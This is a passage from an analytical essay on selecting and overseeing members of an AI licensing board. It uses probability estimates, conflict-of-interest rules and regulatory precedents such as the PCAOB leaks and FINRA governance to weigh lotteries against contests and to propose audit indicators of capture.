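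Of the 600 applicants, 120 (20%) are self-interested. The screen consists of conflict checks, calls to former staff and a test on two invented safety cases. It rejects half of the self-interested applicants and, by mistake, a tenth of the other 480. That leaves 60 self-interested candidates and 432 others, so the self-interested share falls to 60 ÷ 492, or 12.2%.

The organisers then draw nine names by lot. The chance that exactly k of the nine are self-interested is

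P(k) = C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k)

Here p is the self-interested share of the pool, 0.122, and C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of nine. A self-interested majority needs at least five members. The chance of exactly five is 126 × 0.122^5 × 0.878^4, or 0.20%. Six adds 0.02%, and seven or more add almost nothing, for a total of about 0.2%. The chance of at least one self-interested member is 1 − 0.878^9, or 69%.

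This formula treats each seat as a separate draw from an unchanging pool, which isn't quite true because nobody can take two seats. Computer scientists use the same approximation when they draw committees from a network in which an attacker may control some of the machines. *Biscotti* (2018) treats the result as an upper bound on the chance of a hostile majority, and *How to generate a fault-resilient network at a lower cost* (2023) notes that the approximation should be accurate for a small committee and a large pool. Here the approximation gives a 0.22% chance of a majority, and the exact chance is 0.20%.

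The calculation also assumes that all self-interested members want the same thing. If half of them served one interest and half served its rival, the chance that a given interest held a majority would be less than 0.01%.

If Sunstein's five-seat board were filled from the same pool, it would have a 1.5% chance of a self-interested majority and a 48% chance of at least one self-interested member. A larger board is less likely to have a self-interested majority, but it gives more people access to secrets.

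### When candidates have to win their seats

Now suppose candidates compete for the seats by giving speeches, collecting endorsements and meeting the appointer. Self-interested people try harder, and this triples their odds of winning a seat. The ratio of self-interested people to others in the pool is 60 to 432. Tripling it gives 180 to 432, so the self-interested share of winners is 180 ÷ 612, or 29%.

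| Self-interested members on the board | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 31% | 39% | 22% | 7% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Contest | 4% | 16% | 27% | 26% | 17% | 9% |

A self-interested majority is about 40 times as likely with a contest as with the lottery. Tripling the odds is a pessimistic assumption, since most experiments on who seeks power found modest effects. If a contest raised the odds by only half, the self-interested share would be 17% and the chance of a majority would be 1%.

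The other assumptions matter too. In each row below, one of them changes and the rest stay the same:

| Change | Self-interested share of pool | Majority, lottery | At least one, lottery | Majority, contest | At least one, contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0.2% | 69% | 9% | 96% |
| No screen | 20% | 2% | 87% | 33% | 99% |
| Screen rejects 38% of self-interested applicants and 18% of others | 16% | 0.7% | 79% | 19% | 98% |
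| 40% of applicants are self-interested | 27% | 7% | 94% | 56% | Over 99% |
| 8% of applicants are self-interested | 5% | 0.002% | 35% | 0.3% | 70% |
| One in ten of the other members changes in office | 12%, then 21% on the board (lottery) | 2% | 88% | 20% | 98% |

The third row assumes a screen about as accurate as an integrity test, using the more favourable estimate, so the original screen has to be more accurate than a questionnaire alone can be. The fourth row shows what could happen if developers encouraged their friends to apply.

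The organisers could achieve the result in the fifth row by approaching suitable people who would not have applied. If this lowers the share of self-interested candidates in the initial pool from 20% to 8%, a contest is about as safe as a lottery was with the original applicants. Recruitment is also the only change in the table that makes a board with no self-interested members likely.

In the last row, selection goes as planned, but a tenth of the honest members later start serving a narrow interest. The chance that members serving such an interest hold a majority rises about as much as it would if the board had never screened anyone. A designer who spent the whole budget on selection would therefore leave much of the risk in place.

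### One bad member and the secrets

A self-interested member who is outvoted eight to one can't get a dangerous model licensed, but can still leak confidential documents. In 2018, American authorities charged six accountants over leaks from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms. According to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, a supervisor named Brian Sweet downloaded confidential inspection material while preparing to leave for a job at KPMG, one of the firms the board inspected. The SEC found that senior people at KPMG wanted lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine because the firm had done badly in earlier inspections.

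An AI board would hold more valuable secrets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warned in July 2026 that a body with early access to every leading lab's models would become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

The 69% applies only to the first nine members. If three members are replaced every two years, 21 people will have served within ten years, even if nobody leaves early. If the candidate pool stays the same, the chance that at least one of the 21 is self-interested is 93%. Whoever writes the rules on secrets should therefore assume that the board has such a member.

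The European Commission's rules for its panel of AI experts offer a model. When the panel wants confidential information from a developer, at least a third of the members must authorise the request. Only the expert leading the task and up to two contributors may see the documents, and only for a limited time. The AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

On the imaginary board, a separate draw for each developer picks three members to read its secret documents in a secure room. The chance that at least one of the three is self-interested is 32%, less than half the figure for the whole board. A single self-interested member would see the secrets of 1.7 developers on average, instead of all five. A member who starts discussing a job elsewhere loses access that day, a rule that might have stopped Sweet.

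But this protection requires the other six members to vote without having read everything. It also leaves a 4% chance that at least two of the three readers are self-interested, about 18 times the chance of a self-interested majority on the full board. Permanent staff should therefore write the summary of the evidence, and any three members should be able to insist that the whole board read a disputed document.

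### When one person makes all the choices

The 0.2% chance of a self-interested majority also depends on nobody coordinating the choices. Suppose a minister picks all nine members, and there is a 12.2% chance that the minister serves a narrow interest. A minister who does picks nine allies of that interest, and otherwise the board has none. The average number of self-interested members is still 1.1, as with the lottery, but the chance of a majority is 12.2%, or 55 times as high.

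A lottery doesn't protect the board if someone controls the shortlist. Suppose the screening panel cuts the 492 candidates to 45 finalists. Since 60 of the candidates are self-interested, whoever controls the shortlist could fill every place with them, and even a fair public draw would then produce nine self-interested members. Even a 2% chance of this would be about nine times as large as the risk the binomial formula gives.

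A longer shortlist limits the damage. If the panel has to pass the better half of the candidates, or 246 people, even a wholly corrupt panel can include only the same 60, or 24% of the list, and the chance of a self-interested majority falls to 4%. But if the candidates' test scores follow a bell curve, the average finalist on the longer list scores about one standard deviation lower than one on a list of the best 45. The real loss of expertise is smaller, since the test measures ability imperfectly, but it is still the board's largest.

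### Who runs the selection

Three screeners vet the candidates, and nobody appoints members directly. The legislature, the senior judges and the national academy of sciences each list ten people willing to be screeners, and a public draw takes one from each list. Candidates pass if two of the three approve them. A rejected candidate receives reasons and can appeal to a court.

The screeners may not discuss candidates with developers or politicians. The California Government Code's *Citizens Redistricting Commission Selection Process* (2021) similarly bars the auditors who choose the finalists from communicating with legislators about any applicant until they present their list.

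The board reserves three seats for people who can assess an advanced AI system themselves, three for experts in law or regulation, and three for experts in other fields, such as security and medicine. Without reserved seats, a draw could easily produce a board on which nobody understood the evidence. But technical experts are the candidates most likely to have ties to developers. Suppose 90 of the 492 candidates are technical experts, and 27 of the 60 self-interested candidates are among them. Reserving three seats for this group raises the chance of a self-interested majority from 0.2% to 0.4%, and the chance of at least one self-interested member from 69% to 79%. It is reasonable to accept this added risk to get three members who can read a safety case.

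Reserved seats can't cover every speciality. If ten of 50 technical candidates understand biological risks, a random draw of three will miss all ten about half the time. California's commissioners fill such gaps by choosing the last six members. The AI board instead hires specialists in the subjects its members don't know, which also keeps members from giving seats to their friends.

### Conflicts, terms and the experts they cost

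Four of the board's conditions would make some of the 90 technical candidates withdraw:

| Condition | Technical candidates who withdraw |
|---|---|
| Members sell all shares in AI developers | 10 |
| Members work full time and hold no other official role | 5 |
| Members serve one six-year term and can never return | 10 |
| Members may not work for any large developer for two years afterwards | 15 |

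Fifty candidates remain, enough to fill three seats, but the share who are self-interested depends on who withdraws. If people withdraw regardless of their motives, 15 of the 50 will be self-interested, still 30%. If only honest candidates withdraw, all 27 self-interested ones stay and make up 54%. The job ban is the condition most likely to have this effect, so the board pays former members $250,000 a year until the ban ends. With an average of three former members under the ban, this costs $750,000 a year.

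Former employees of a developer may join, but they may not vote on that company's models for two years. If the five developers bring equal numbers of cases, a former employee misses about 7% of the votes in a six-year term. Banning anyone who left a developer in the past two years might remove another 25 of the 50 technical candidates.

Zenner argued that the best people in AI often have some contact with industry, such as research grants or contracts to test models, and that this is acceptable if enough of a panel's members have no such ties. This argument suits an advisory panel better than a board whose members each have a vote, but it supports having members with old ties recuse themselves rather than excluding them. Zenner also wanted members in their 20s and 30s who work on advanced AI. Six years away from research would be especially hard for them. Most members of the EU's panel work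 in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

Another draw staggers the terms. In each of the three groups, one founding member serves two years, one serves four and one serves six. Later members all serve six years, so each group loses one person every two years. Candidates must accept the seat before they know which term they will get. The drawback is that three founding members leave soon after learning the job, and the whole board is inexperienced during its first year.

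The members take turns as chair on a random schedule, so that nobody gains much by befriending one person. California's first redistricting commission did this too, and each vice-chair moved up to chair to provide some continuity (California Citizens Redistricting Commission, *2010 CA Citizens Redistricting Commission*). Rotation means an unusually good chair can't stay in the role, but permanent staff can handle much of the planning.

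Only a court can remove a member, and only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job. The board therefore has to keep a mediocre member, possibly for six years. The government can ask the court to suspend someone on full pay for up to 90 days while it examines the evidence.

In the United States this protection would probably fail after *Trump v. Slaughter*. Sunstein suggested that a president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause, but acknowledged that nobody could enforce the promise. Reserving seats for the opposition would not be a reliable substitute either. By law, no party may hold more than three of the Federal Trade Commission's five seats, but NPR reported that President Trump dismissed its two Democrats and did not fill their seats, so only Republicans remained.

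### The first vacancy

The board will probably lose at least one member in its first year. If each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one of the nine leaves is 61%.

A new search would take too long. Applications for California's 2020 commission opened on 10 June 2019, and the deadline for drawing its first eight members was almost 13 months later, on 5 July 2020, according to the California State Auditor's *Application & Selection Process*. The AI board therefore keeps its pool of qualified candidates until the next call, much as the European Commission keeps a reserve list for its panel.

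Suppose a technical member resigns in the eighth month to care for a parent. Of the 50 technical candidates, 47 were not drawn the first time. The organisers ask them to update their declarations and find that five have joined developers and four are no longer willing to serve. They draw one of the other 38 within 30 days, and that person serves the rest of the original term. The member who resigned remains under the two-year job ban.

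The replacement also needs time to learn. For a few months the board has only two technical members with experience of its work, and perhaps only one who can vote if the other used to work for the applicant. The board can borrow an expert from a government institute, but only as a non-voting adviser.

### What to monitor

Nobody can count self-interested members directly, so the board has to watch for indirect signs and collect data on them from the start, which older regulators have often failed to do. The GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* found that a lack of data had hampered the Federal Reserve's policies on conflicts of interest. CU Times' *OCC Lacks Policies to Avoid Regulatory Capture, GAO Says* (2019) reported that GAO auditors had also found problems at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, where managers did not actively check for financial conflicts when they assigned staff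 to examine large banks, and did not analyse data on who was joining and leaving.

For the AI board, the national audit office collects the figures and publishes them every year:

| What to count | Ordinary reading | Alarming reading |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with ties to developers or their main donors | A similar share at each call | The share rises by half, or dozens of applicants have the same employer or funder |
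| People who refuse a seat after the draw | About one in ten | Three of nine refuse, or two of those who refuse join the same developer |
| Recusals | They match the members' declared ties | A member with a declared tie votes anyway, or fewer than six members vote in a quarter of cases |
| Votes against the staff's advice | They favour different developers, or none | One member's votes repeatedly favour the same developer |
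| Vacancies | Filled within 30 days | A seat stays empty for 90 days |
| Members' next jobs | Universities, government and varied employers | A third of former members work for developers within a year of the ban's end |

These thresholds are also assumptions, and they will sometimes be crossed by chance. If each person drawn has a 10% chance of refusing, three or more of the nine will refuse about 5% of the time. But even two refusals would be worrying if both came from the candidates most critical of developers, because someone may be offering those people jobs or threatening them.

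A member's votes against the staff's advice are more informative than a long run of approvals. Suppose a member has overruled the staff four times, each time in favour of the same developer. If each vote were equally likely to favour any of the five developers, all four would favour the same one only 0.8% of the time. But if all nine members had overruled the staff four times, there would be about a 7% chance that at least one would show this pattern. The audit office should therefore examine the cases before accusing anyone. It should also look for members who repeatedly vote against one developer.

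When a former board member joins an AI developer, the audit office should review the member's votes from their last two years in office, and a tough record would count in the member's favour. Mondaq's *GAO Recommends Enhancements to FDIC Risk Supervision* reports that American auditors found the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises about 3,300 financial institutions, had no process for deciding when to review the work of examiners who had accepted jobs with the firms it regulated.

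Members' interests can also change after screening. The Council on Foreign Relations described a concern about "composition drift" at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers, in which public representatives acquire new conflicts of interest while in office and the board's priorities shift with them. The audit office should therefore compare members' declarations every year. It would be alarming if four of the nine had acquired ties to the same donor since joining, even if each tie were small.

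Changes to the board's own rules also need watching. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, whose public governors must outnumber its industry governors. On 2 November FINRA asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The proposal would also let governors serve nine consecutive years instead of six. The existing balance dates from a 1996 case in which the commission found that traders had gained undue influence over FINRA's predecessor.

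FINRA argues that it no longer has the conflict behind that case, because its predecessor sold the Nasdaq stock market in 2006. It also says a smaller board with more industry expertise would work better, and it would keep a public majority on its audit committee. The commission had only begun to consider the request in November. Some of FINRA's case may be right, but if the members of an AI licensing board asked for longer terms and more seats for developers, the legislature should treat the request as a warning sign, even if every figure in the audit office's table looked normal.
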